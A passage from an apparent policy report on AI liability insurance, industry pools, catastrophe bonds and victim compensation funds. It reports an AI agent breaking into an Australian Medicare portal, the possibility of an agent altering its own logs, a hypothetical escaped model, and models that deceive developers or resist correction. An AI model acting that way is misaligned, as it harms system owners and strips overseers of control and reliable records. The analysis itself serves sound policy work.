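The cap on the responsible developer's share is also hard to justify if that developer is rich. Suppose the developer in the containment case could pay $40 billion before going bankrupt. If it had to pay that much and the other five paid $5 billion each, the state or the victims would bear $34.5 billion of the losses instead of $69.5 billion. Capping only the innocent developers' shares would still let them know the most they could owe. Insurers would lose some of the certainty that supporters of a cap want for them, but they already limit their own losses through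 the policy.

In the shared-model case, the pool would help deployers only if the law also overrode contract terms that limit developers' liability. CSIS points out that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that other developers have similar terms. A deployer that compensated its own customers might therefore recover almost nothing from the developer, or from a pool that paid only what the developer legally owed.

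### How AI differs from nuclear power

The nuclear pool has 95 reactors, so it can lose one owner's contribution and still raise nearly all the money. If the developer at fault in the AI example went bankrupt, the pool would lose a sixth of its contributions, and the other five developers would owe $2.3 billion each after a $12 billion accident. An accident that turned the public or investors against AI could also leave all six short of money when their payments fell due. Nuclear owners face a milder version of this problem. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) examined how assessments would affect the owners' cash flow in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the NRC. An AI regulator should examine this for developers every year, because their finances can change much faster than a utility's.

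AI developers also compete with each other more than US nuclear utilities did when they set up INPO. Most of those utilities had a local monopoly, so they could let each other's engineers inspect their reactors without losing customers to them. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's unreleased models would learn trade secrets. The inspectors would therefore have to work for the pool, under strict limits on what they could tell its members.

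AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. A reactor runs for decades, and inspectors can compare it with dozens of similar ones, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months. The pool would also need a rule for when a new company has become dangerous enough that it should join. Without one, the next accident might come from a developer that had paid nothing into the pool.

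CSIS adds that a nuclear accident happens at one reactor in a known location, while a failure in an AI model can affect thousands of businesses with no common regulator. This makes it harder to decide what counts as one AI accident and who may claim.

An escaped model could also damage computers in dozens of countries at once. Foreign victims might sue in their own courts, and a US pool would have to decide whether to compensate them. A treaty provides for countries to share the cost of nuclear accidents, but the NRC says the treaty would add at most about $57 million after an accident in the United States. A developer in a country outside the scheme might contribute nothing even if its model caused the damage.

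### Mutuals and compulsory pools

Trout would prefer frontier developers to form a mutual. Each would pay a premium based on how risky its systems were and how much it used them. The mutual could pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund, inspect its members, and require them all to take the same precautions. No member would control the board, so the mutual would be more independent than a captive.

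A mutual can also collect money before an accident, so that it keeps what a member has paid even if that member later goes bankrupt. But if six developers each paid $500 million a year and had no accidents, they would need ten years to collect the $30 billion that members in the worked example commit from the first day through assessments. A sensible mutual would combine advance payments with assessments and buy reinsurance. Trout and colleagues don't expect traditional insurers to provide most of the mutual's capacity.

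A mutual is less likely to catch mistakes that all its members share. If every developer underestimates the same danger, the mutual may underestimate it too, especially if it hires its experts from those developers. With only six members, a few could also form a majority and choose rules that suit them. Antitrust law gives some protection because, as Trout notes, the mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer. If the law made this insurance compulsory, refusing to admit a company would shut it out of the industry, so a regulator should be able to review the mutual's decisions.

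If developers won't form a mutual, Trout suggests governments could require them to buy catastrophe cover and more or less force insurers to sell it through a joint company. US states did something similar for doctors in the 1970s, when malpractice insurers were leaving the market. A joint company would bring in money and judgement from outside the AI industry. Twenty insurers that each risked $500 million could provide $10 billion of cover.

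Trout concedes that a compulsory pool would probably charge higher premiums than a mutual and have more hostile relations with developers. The government might also set the wrong price. If the price were too low, the insurers' other customers would subsidise AI developers, and some insurers might leave the market to avoid joining. Compulsion can make insurers use more of their capital for AI, but it doesn't create new capital. A compulsory pool therefore seems more useful as a threat that persuades developers to form a mutual than as a policy to carry out.

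### Making the industry pay what one developer can't

Under a proposal published in Lawfare for "shared residual liability", if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Their shares would depend on how risky they were, which the government could estimate from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These risk-based shares are modeled on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which protects US bank deposits and charges riskier banks more.

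Suppose a developer causes $12 billion of damage and can pay only $4 billion. The other five must cover the remaining $8 billion. If the formula gives them shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, they pay $2.4 billion, $2 billion, $1.6 billion, $1.2 billion and $800 million. The developer at fault loses everything it has before anyone else pays, so it has more reason to be careful than it would under equal assessments.

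The FDIC shows that an industry can pay for its members' failures. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed in 2023, the FDIC charged other banks about $16 billion for the cost of protecting the two banks' uninsured depositors. It could spread that cost over more than 100 banks, but in the containment case only five other developers would share the bill. If the developer at fault could pay $40 billion, the other five would owe an average of $12 billion each. That could bankrupt some of them, and the survivors would then owe even more. A limit on each developer's share would prevent this chain of bankruptcies, but it would leave some damage unpaid.

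Another weakness is that the formula uses only computing power and revenue, which indicate how much AI a company builds and sells but not how carefully it does so. A developer that spent $1 billion on containment would owe the same as an equally large rival that spent nothing. The formula should therefore also use audit results, even though developers would argue about them.

### Catastrophe bonds

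A catastrophe bond lets investors take on part of an insurer's or company's risk. A separate legal entity holds the investors' money in safe assets. If no catastrophe of the kind specified in the bond happens before it ends, they get their money back, having earned high interest in the meantime. If one happens, some or all of the money goes towards paying for it. Unlike assessments on developers, this money is available from the start.

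*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by Weil and Reti, proposes such bonds for AI. They guess that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want to be paid 10–14% a year. At those rates, five developers each paying $10 million a year could buy roughly $350–500 million of cover. They think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

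Even $5 billion is only 5% of the damage in the containment case, and developers would be paying five to seven times the expected loss. Investors charge so much partly because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. An AI catastrophe would also probably lower the price of technology shares, so the bonds would lose money just when many investors were losing it elsewhere. Hurricane bonds, by contrast, are attractive because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market. Reti and Weil suggest investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but this would cost money.

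The bond's terms must specify what releases the money. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of computing power without permission, would release the money quickly, but the incident might be harmless. Releasing the money once total losses across the industry passed a threshold would avoid arguments over whose model was responsible, but it would make careful developers pay for careless ones. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside after a measurable event and paying it out once a court confirms liability. That would assure victims that the money existed, though they would still have to wait for it.

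They also want developers with good safety assessments to pay lower interest, which would be useful but would require someone to do the assessments. Trout and colleagues object that catastrophe bonds can't replace standards, audits and insurers' own investigations, because developers know far more about their systems than investors do. Such bonds already exist in cyber insurance, but they provide only about 0.5% of cover.

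A failed sale of the bond would be weak evidence about the danger of AI. Reti and Weil argue that it would still be informative, since it could mean that the risk is higher than developers assume, but it could also mean that investors didn't understand the bond.

### What happened to terrorism insurance

Before September 2001, US insurers generally covered terrorism without charging separately for it, much as many now cover AI. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, according to Trout, and they quickly limited the cover or stopped selling it. Banks often refuse to lend for a large building without such insurance, so construction projects stalled. Airlines had similar problems. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including $42 billion in property damage as well as lost output. They attribute most of the cost to fear, but think the loss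 of insurance made it worse.

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government pays part of the largest losses. Under the rules in force in 2026, the government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies that the attack was terrorism and insurers' combined losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business the act covers. The government then pays 80% of the rest.

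An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million. If total losses in a year exceed $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has paid its deductible has to pay for the excess.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. "Straight" is a little strong, because the Treasury can recover some of its payments afterwards through a surcharge on business insurance. But the surcharge falls on policyholders in general, so it gives an insurer little reason to avoid covering too many buildings in one likely target area. Britain's Pool Re, which insurers and the government set up in 1993 after IRA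 bombings in London, is a better model for AI because it charges insurers premiums and pays the government for its guarantee.

A backstop also creates problems when it expires. The US programme lapsed briefly at the end of 2014. *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office, reports that exclusions insurers had filed with state regulators took effect automatically, and policyholders lost their terrorism cover without notice. Something similar could happen with AI after a catastrophe, because US regulators have already approved most of the AI exclusions insurers have filed.

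The terrorism insurance programme was due to expire at the end of 2027, but in December 2026 the House followed the Senate in passing an extension to 2034 and sent it to President Trump (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*). A programme that Congress created as a temporary measure could therefore last at least 32 years. Anyone who designs a temporary backstop for AI should expect it to become permanent and should charge for it from the start.

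### Would existing backstops cover AI?

The terrorism programme can cover a cyberattack if the Treasury secretary certifies it as terrorism. It wouldn't cover the containment case, which was an accident during a test, because the law requires that a person acted to coerce the public or influence the government. Even for deliberate attacks, Hermann questions in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* whether the certification rules could work for a cyber catastrophe. Investigators may need months to find out who was responsible and may never learn the motive.

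In May, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) urged the Treasury to recommend a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses. This could help victims in the containment case who had cyber insurance, since their insurers might be able to claim whether or not the break-in was terrorism. It would do less to make developers careful, because the money would come from the victims' insurers and the government, so the programme would need a right to recover its payments from the developer.

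### Proposals for an AI backstop in 2026

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI now but introduce it in stages, once there is enough accident data to set its terms. The law would have to define the kind of model failure it covers, the size of loss that triggers payment and the official who certifies the event. Trout and colleagues suggest combining a developer mutual, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government money, but leave the details to later work.

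China's government has moved in a similar direction, mainly to help companies adopt new technology rather than to prepare for a catastrophe. CSIS describes guidelines from March 2026 that call for a national system of reserves to support specialised insurance in priority industries, including AI.

Some experts doubt that AI needs this kind of help. CSIS reports that the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about insuring AI to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies pay some claims and a specialised market is growing. They may well be right about everyday accidents, but growth in the market for $50 million policies is little evidence that insurers could cover a $100 billion loss.

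A state backstop has an expected cost even if it never pays out. CSIS overlooks this when it replies that the backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right. Suppose the containment case has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and the state agrees to pay the remaining $69.5 billion. That promise costs taxpayers an average of $69.5 million a year, even if decades pass without a payment. If developers don't pay for it, they will have too little reason to reduce the risk.

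Trout and colleagues point out that the government is already exposed, since it would probably help victims or rescue important companies after a catastrophe no matter what it had said beforehand. If it promised this help explicitly, it could ask for something in return, such as fees, better security and more disclosure. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous abilities, which no private evaluator could produce. The best argument for agreeing on a backstop early is that the government will have much less bargaining power once thousands of victims are waiting for money.

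### What no fund can cover

Insurance and taxes move money from people who haven't suffered a loss to people who have, so they work less well as the share of people who suffer grows. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone, roughly two years of federal revenue. If AI helped someone cause a worse pandemic, the government could borrow and print money, but it couldn't replace the lost workers, doctors and goods. Money also can't compensate people who died, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no survivors to compensate.

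Reti and Weil argue that insuring smaller losses can still make these catastrophes less likely. A developer with poor control over its test environments is more likely both to let a model break into one company and to lose control of the model permanently. An insurer that demands better containment therefore reduces both risks.

Suppose a developer has a one-in-200 chance each year of causing a $12 billion accident, and a smaller chance of causing a catastrophe that no fund could cover. A precaution that costs $20 million a year would halve both chances. The insurable accident has an expected cost of $60 million a year, so the precaution saves $30 million and is worth buying for that reason alone. Everyone else also benefits from the lower chance of a catastrophe without paying for it. But if the precaution cost $40 million a year, the insurers and the industry pool would have no financial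 reason to pay for it, even though halving the chance of a catastrophe might be worth far more.

The argument also depends on the same precautions reducing both dangers. Suppose the developer could spend its $20 million either on a filter that stops common break-ins or on research into whether its models are deceiving it. An insurer would probably prefer the filter because it would reduce claims sooner. If a model behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction, there might be no smaller accidents to insure, and years without a claim would make the developer look safe. For that kind of risk, governments would have to require the research directly, or stop a developer from going ahead until the research was done.

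## Getting compensation to injured people

Even a large insurance policy or industry fund helps only the victims who manage to claim on it. To be compensated, someone harmed by an AI system has to notice the harm, trace it to that system, find a company that owes them money, prove what caused the loss, agree an amount and collect it, and a valid claim can fail at any step.

### Noticing the harm and tracing it

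The first two steps took months when OpenAI breached an Australian government website. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from one health agency and failed. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to parliament:

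- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- On 11 September, the agency's security staff saw the email.
- On 15 September, they confirmed the weakness that the agent had used.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September, 97 days after the breach.

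Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed the break-in, so for 83 days it couldn't have claimed compensation from anyone. OpenAI's email explained how the agent got in and what it read, and offered supporting evidence, but OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of notification inadequate. It recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that the government plans to make reporting compulsory.

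A report to a regulator helps victims only if someone passes it on to them. The law should also require the company to tell victims directly which system was involved, what it did and when, and what records the company has kept.

Individuals often have less evidence than a government agency. Jake Moffatt at least had a screenshot of the Air Canada chatbot's answer. A job applicant rejected by an AI system may see only a rejection email from the employer. Applicants need the deployer to tell them that it used AI and to give them a copy of the decision record if they ask.

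### Separating a faulty model from a faulty set-up

Victims who know which system harmed them may still need to prove whether the developer's model or the deployer's set-up was at fault. Trout and colleagues describe how an investigator could find out. The investigator first collects the logs and reconstructs what the system received, what it produced and which tools it used in between. The investigator then runs the same prompts on the model alone, without the deployer's instructions, documents or tools. The investigator also checks the data the deployer used to adjust the model, the documents the system looked up, and whether the deployer's instructions pushed the model towards a bad answer.

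A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the investigator has to repeat the test. Suppose a deployer's complete system misreads a date in 40 of 1,000 runs, and the model alone does so in 2 of 1,000. The set-up then seems to account for 38 of the 40 errors, or 95%. If the model alone fails 25 times instead, the set-up accounts for only 15 of the 40, or 38%. Courts usually ask whether the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the loss. In the second case, a customer suing the deployer over its set-up could lose, even though the set-up caused more than a third of the errors.

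This method doesn't always work. The developer may have withdrawn the model or changed it without notice. The agent may have followed malicious text on someone else's web page that has since disappeared. The agent may also have altered its own logs, a possibility METR raised after the July breach. Researchers can sometimes study a model's internal activity for clues, but Trout and colleagues say that experts don't agree on how reliable the tools for this are. The tools also require access that developers are reluctant to give, because it could expose trade secrets.

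A company may also delete its logs before the victim asks for them. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but a victim normally has three years to sue under the EU's new product liability rules. Once a company learns of a possible injury, it should have to keep the relevant logs until that period ends. If it deletes them, the court should presume that its system caused the loss, so that the company doesn't benefit from destroying the evidence.

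Even with good logs, most claims are too small to justify a full investigation. According to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026), OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day on reviewing data about its agents' attacks. One day of that spending would be two and a half times the average deployer's total losses in the shared-model case, where a defect in one model harms the customers of 5,000 deployers in the same week.

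Victims with small claims therefore need a rule that gets them paid before anyone settles this question. The simplest rule lets the customer recover everything from the deployer, and leaves the deployer or its insurer to seek a share from the developer.

### Agreeing the amount and collecting it

Some losses take a long time to value. If an AI agent wipes a company's database, the company may need months to work out how many customers it lost as a result. An insurer can reduce the hardship of waiting by paying the undisputed part of the claim at once and arguing about the rest later.

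A settlement can also keep the investigators' findings secret. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers and reinsurers make a structured report on the cause a condition of settling any major claim. The reports would help insurers and standard-setters prevent the next accident, but other victims of the same defect would benefit only if they could see them.

Finally, the victim has to collect the money. The defendant may be bankrupt, its insurance policy may exclude AI, or earlier claimants may have used up the policy's limit.

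### Four routes to payment

| Route | What the victim must show | Who pays the victim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Legal liability, cause and loss | The defendant or its insurer | Slow and expensive, and the defendant may be unable to pay |
| Direct claim on the liability insurer | Usually the same | The insurer | Limits and exclusions may still apply |
| Insurer that pays first | That the insured system caused the loss | The insurer, which then pursues whoever was at fault | Works only if the system is insured |
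| No-fault fund | That the injury fits the fund's rules | The fund | Rules may be narrow, and people can still dispute the cause |

A direct claim against the insurer mainly protects the victim from the defendant's bankruptcy, because the insurer's money goes to the victim instead of other creditors. In most US states, victims generally can't sue the insurer until they have won against its customer. Britain lets them claim directly if the customer is insolvent, but they still have to prove the customer was liable.

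Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 goes further for self-driving cars. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame. It can refuse to pay for the policyholder's own injuries if they resulted from tampering with the software or skipping an update that the policyholder should have known was critical to safety. It must still pay other victims. There is little evidence yet of how well this works, because Britain is still introducing self-driving cars.

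After paying, the insurer can recover from anyone who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. A similar rule would suit AI because an insurer can afford an investigation that a victim can't. In the shared-model case, an insurer that had paid $100 million to the customers of 500 deployers could sensibly spend $1 million finding out what went wrong. It would also have hundreds of claims to compare.

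An insurer that pays a deployer's claim normally takes over the deployer's rights against the developer, subject to any contract term that limits what the developer owes. Under the 2018 act, the insurer's right to recover depends on what the manufacturer owed the victim, so the manufacturer's contract with the car's owner doesn't limit it. An AI version of this rule may not cover purely financial losses, because the developer may owe the victim nothing for them. It would need to make developers liable to insurers for such losses, or deployers' insurers would pay for defects they couldn't prevent.

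Britain already has a pay-first rule for some financial losses. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. They must refund up to £85,000, normally within five business days, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. The rule doesn't cover honest mistakes, so it wouldn't help the wholesaler in the payments case, whose agent mixes up invoices. But lawmakers could write a similar rule for consumers whose AI agents pay the wrong person.

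### What existing funds achieve

The figures below are approximate.

| | US vaccine injury programme | International oil pollution funds | UK Motor Insurers' Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays in | Vaccine makers, through a tax of 75 cents per disease on each dose | Companies in member countries that receive over 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea | Motor insurers, according to how much business they do |
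| Who qualifies | People with a listed injury, or who prove that a vaccine caused it | People, businesses and governments with losses from a tanker spill in a member country | Victims of uninsured or untraced drivers |
| Typical award | About $400,000 on average, with at most $250,000 for pain and suffering | The proven loss, or a percentage of it if the money won't stretch | Roughly what a court would award |
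| Delay | Often several years | Most claims settle without a court; disputes over large spills can last over a decade | Months for simple claims, years for severe injuries |
| Administrative cost | $57 million in 2023, plus claimants' legal fees | £5 million a year for the secretariat, plus the cost of handling each spill | Included in the insurers' levy |

The vaccine programme is the closest of the three to a pure no-fault fund. It presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is listed in the programme's table and appeared within the time given there. For example, a certain kind of shoulder injury must have begun within 48 hours of the injection. People with unlisted injuries have to prove the cause, and medical experts often disagree about it. Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but its auditors found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken years.

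The programme spends roughly 30–40 cents on administration for each dollar it awards, excluding legal fees. A US Chamber of Commerce study estimated that 53 cents of every dollar spent on the US tort system reached claimants, which means about 89 cents of costs for each dollar of compensation. The Chamber lobbies for limits on lawsuits, so its study may overstate these costs. A no-fault fund can probably save money, but it may still be slow or expensive.

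The oil funds pay only after the shipowner and its insurer have paid up to their own limit. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the fund expected claims to exceed its limit and at first paid only 15% of each accepted loss. Paying everyone the same share was fairer than paying early claimants in full and leaving nothing for the rest, but fishermen and hotel owners had to wait for most of their money.

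Victims who claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau generally have to show that the driver was to blame, so it isn't a no-fault fund. Its experience is still useful for AI accidents in which nobody can identify the model. If a driver is untraced, the bureau usually won't pay for damaged property unless someone was also badly hurt, because people could easily invent such claims. An AI fund would face the same problem, since a company whose own employee had deleted a database could blame an unknown agent.

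### Designs for an AI fund

Haykel, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests starting with pilots in areas where the risks are well defined. One would cover unauthorised transactions by AI financial agents above a minimum amount. The fund would publish a schedule of payments for each type of harm. Victims of severe harm could still sue, as they can in US states with no-fault car insurance. Alternatively, the fund could pay first and recover the money afterwards, as the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund does. People with oil spill claims normally go to the responsible company first, and can go to that fund if the company hasn't settled within 90 days.

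A no-fault fund has to decide whether an AI system caused the harm, and the vaccine programme shows how long disputes over causation can last. Haykel understates this work by saying that a no-fault scheme need only verify that harm occurred and that it falls within a covered category.

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes separate compensation pools for finance, healthcare and human resources. Large users and suppliers of AI would have to join, such as employers that use it to make over 10,000 employment decisions a year. Members would pay according to how much AI they used and how safely. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover the money from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking had caused the harm.

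Afroze models the pools on the mutual clubs that insure most of the world's large ships. These clubs are a good precedent for sharing large losses, but they have traditionally had a rule of reimbursing a shipowner only after it has paid the victim. A bankrupt owner's victims could therefore get nothing unless the law overrode that rule. Afroze's design avoids this by letting victims claim directly. Each pool would keep losses up to $50 million and share those from $50 million to $500 million with the other two. This sharing would protect the pools less well against a fault in a widely used model, which could cause losses in all three pools at once.

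Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, compares schemes for vaccines, nuclear accidents and financial crises, but doesn't propose a specific fund. Tran concludes that AI will probably need some combination of strict liability, channelled liability, shared funds and agreements between countries.

### Which injuries should qualify?

Misdirected payments are a good place for a compensation fund to start because bank records show what happened and how much money is missing. The fund should test whether a payment matched the customer's instructions, rather than whether it was authorised. The wholesaler in the payments case had authorised its agent to pay suppliers, but the agent paid the wrong ones. The fund would also need a minimum loss for claims, which would exclude people like the reporter whose agent spent $31.43 on eggs.

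Discrimination is much harder to compensate with standard payments. Afroze suggests fixed sums for people whom a hiring system rejects unfairly, based on the seniority of the job. But if a biased system wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants for ten similar jobs, at most ten of them could have been hired. If the fund paid every applicant for a lost job, it would pay at least 100 times their combined lost wages. It could instead pay each applicant a smaller sum for the lost chance and the unfair treatment, and let anyone who can prove a larger loss claim more.

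Some injuries also take years to appear. Tran notes that one nuclear treaty generally allows ten years to claim for property damage and a later protocol allows 30 years for personal injury. An AI fund could reasonably set a short deadline for claims over wrong payments, which people usually notice within weeks. It would need a longer deadline for psychological harm, which may develop slowly, but the logs may be gone by the time the harm appears. A fund is unlikely to handle such claims well unless it can rely on medical records and presume that the AI caused the harm.

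### Who should pay into the fund?

A flat levy is the easiest to collect, but it gives companies little reason to be careful. Suppose ten developers each cause $10 million of harm a year, and each pays a tenth of the fund's $100 million cost. One of them could halve the harm it causes by spending $3 million. This would save the fund $5 million, but the developer's levy would fall by only $500,000, so it would lose money by being careful. If each developer instead paid for the harm it caused, the same precaution would cut that developer's levy by $5 million.

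Mixed evidence from car insurance suggests that this is a real concern. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that US no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability, increased traffic deaths by about 10%, but David Loughran of RAND found no significant effect. Drivers also have reasons besides liability to avoid crashes, since they might be hurt themselves. A developer whose model harms strangers has fewer such reasons.

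The vaccine tax is flat too, but regulators test and approve every vaccine before sale. If AI systems don't go through similar approval, an AI fund should set its levies by risk and recover as much as it can from the company at fault. Recovering that money requires the same difficult investigation as a lawsuit, but the victim doesn't have to wait for the result.

Membership should also be compulsory because, as Haykel warns, a voluntary fund could suffer from adverse selection.

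Tran finds much more academic support for no-fault compensation than for having taxpayers fund it. The public has a reason to share the cost of vaccine injuries, because vaccines also protect people who don't receive them. But AI companies mostly develop their products for profit, so a state-funded scheme could make the public cover the losses from products that enrich shareholders. Tran makes an exception for projects that the government is closely involved in or directly benefits from. For example, if a tax office used an AI system that wrongly cut people's benefits, taxpayers should pay for the mistake.

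### Claims across borders

A victim in one country may have to sue a developer in another. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it would have raised questions about which country's courts should hear it and whose law applied. Even a victim who wins at home may need a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

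Nuclear treaties avoid some of this by sending all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. That rule is hard to apply to AI accidents. In the Medicare breach, for example, the developer was American and the breached computers were Australian. Letting victims sue at home would be easier for them, but it could produce a race for a limited fund. In the containment case, a frontier model does $100 billion of damage to strangers' systems. Suppose a pool has $30.5 billion and American victims account for $40 billion of the losses. If they won their cases first, they could recover about 76 cents per dollar of losses and leave nothing for anyone else. Dividing the pool in proportion to losses would give every victim 30.5 cents per dollar.

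The oil funds compensate victims in every member country, wherever the ship comes from, and collect money from companies that receive oil there. An AI fund could likewise charge a levy on AI sales in each member country, including sales by foreign companies, and compensate local victims even if the responsible developer's home country refused to join. Companies that run free models on their own computers would have to pay some other way, perhaps based on how much computing power they used.

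Poorer countries may need different terms. Tran warns that large minimum contributions, like the €700 million of private cover in one nuclear treaty, could exclude countries with little capital or weak insurance markets. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the COVAX vaccine-sharing programme offered no-fault compensation in poorer countries, including in conflict zones. It tied payments to each country's income per person, which made the scheme affordable but meant smaller payments for the same injury where incomes were lower. An AI compensation fund could pay financial losses in full everywhere and adjust only payments for pain and suffering for national income.

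### Could anyone claim for the Medicare breach?

Members of the public probably have nothing to claim. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that the prime minister said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information. The portal mostly holds aggregated statistics for researchers.

Services Australia did have costs, including staff time and security work. It wouldn't have much trouble proving who caused them, because OpenAI has admitted that its agent broke in. The dispute would be over whether the law lets Services Australia recover those costs, and how much. OpenAI could say that its agent did no physical damage, and that Services Australia would have had to fix the weakness anyway. Services Australia would have a better claim for the cost of working out what the agent had done than for the cost of the fix.

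A direct claim on OpenAI's insurer would raise the same arguments. A pay-first insurer could reimburse the agency sooner and take on the dispute, if its policy covered break-ins that did no lasting damage. A no-fault fund for personal injuries would pay nothing. The agency's best option is probably to send OpenAI a bill. OpenAI spends over $500,000 a day on its own review, so it could easily pay a modest bill, and it has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the Australian government.

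Much of the public debate has been about punishment rather than compensation. Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh calls for a prosecution. The lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that this would be difficult because an AI agent can't legally intend anything, so prosecutors would have to prove the intention or knowledge of the person or company behind it. An Australian court can order an offender to compensate victims, but only after finding the offence proved. The government also plans a regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*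 (2026). Fines would give developers a reason to be careful, but they normally go to the state, so a new law should separately specify how victims get paid.

If the agent had copied a million patients' records, the 97 days before the public announcement would have mattered far more. Patients wouldn't have known to watch for fraud or keep evidence of it, and many would have struggled to link a later loss to the breach.

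### Two million losses of $500

In the shared-model case, the customers lose $1 billion in total. If each loses $500, there are two million victims. Suppose a claim takes ten hours of a customer's time, worth $35 an hour, and has a 60% chance of success. The customer would give up time worth $350 to gain an average of $300, so it isn't worth claiming. The companies responsible might therefore pay almost nothing, even if every victim had a good case.

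A class action, in which one person sues on behalf of many, can solve this problem. But US companies' contracts often require customers to bring disputes individually to a private arbitrator. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple tried to bring a class action over $30.22 in sales tax charged on a phone advertised as free. The US Supreme Court held that federal law protected the contract's ban on class actions.

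It would be better to pay customers without waiting for them to file claims. The developer knows which version of the model had the defect and when each deployer used it, and the deployers know which customers they served. After a notice from the developer, each deployer could rerun the affected transactions on a corrected model, find the errors and credit customers' accounts. At $5 per customer, this would cost $10 million for two million customers, while separate claims would take $700 million worth of their time. There is a precedent in Amazon's 2025 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, in which the company agreed to refund some Prime customers automatically, up to $51 each.

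Some customers will have moved or closed their accounts, and some deployers will have lost their logs. If the companies responsible paid only for claimed losses, and 5% of customers claimed, they would pay $50 million for $1 billion of harm. A regulator could instead estimate the total loss by checking a random sample of 2,000 customers. If the standard deviation of losses was about equal to their average, the estimate should be within roughly 4% of the total. The regulator could then charge the companies for the whole loss and hold the unclaimed money for late claimants.
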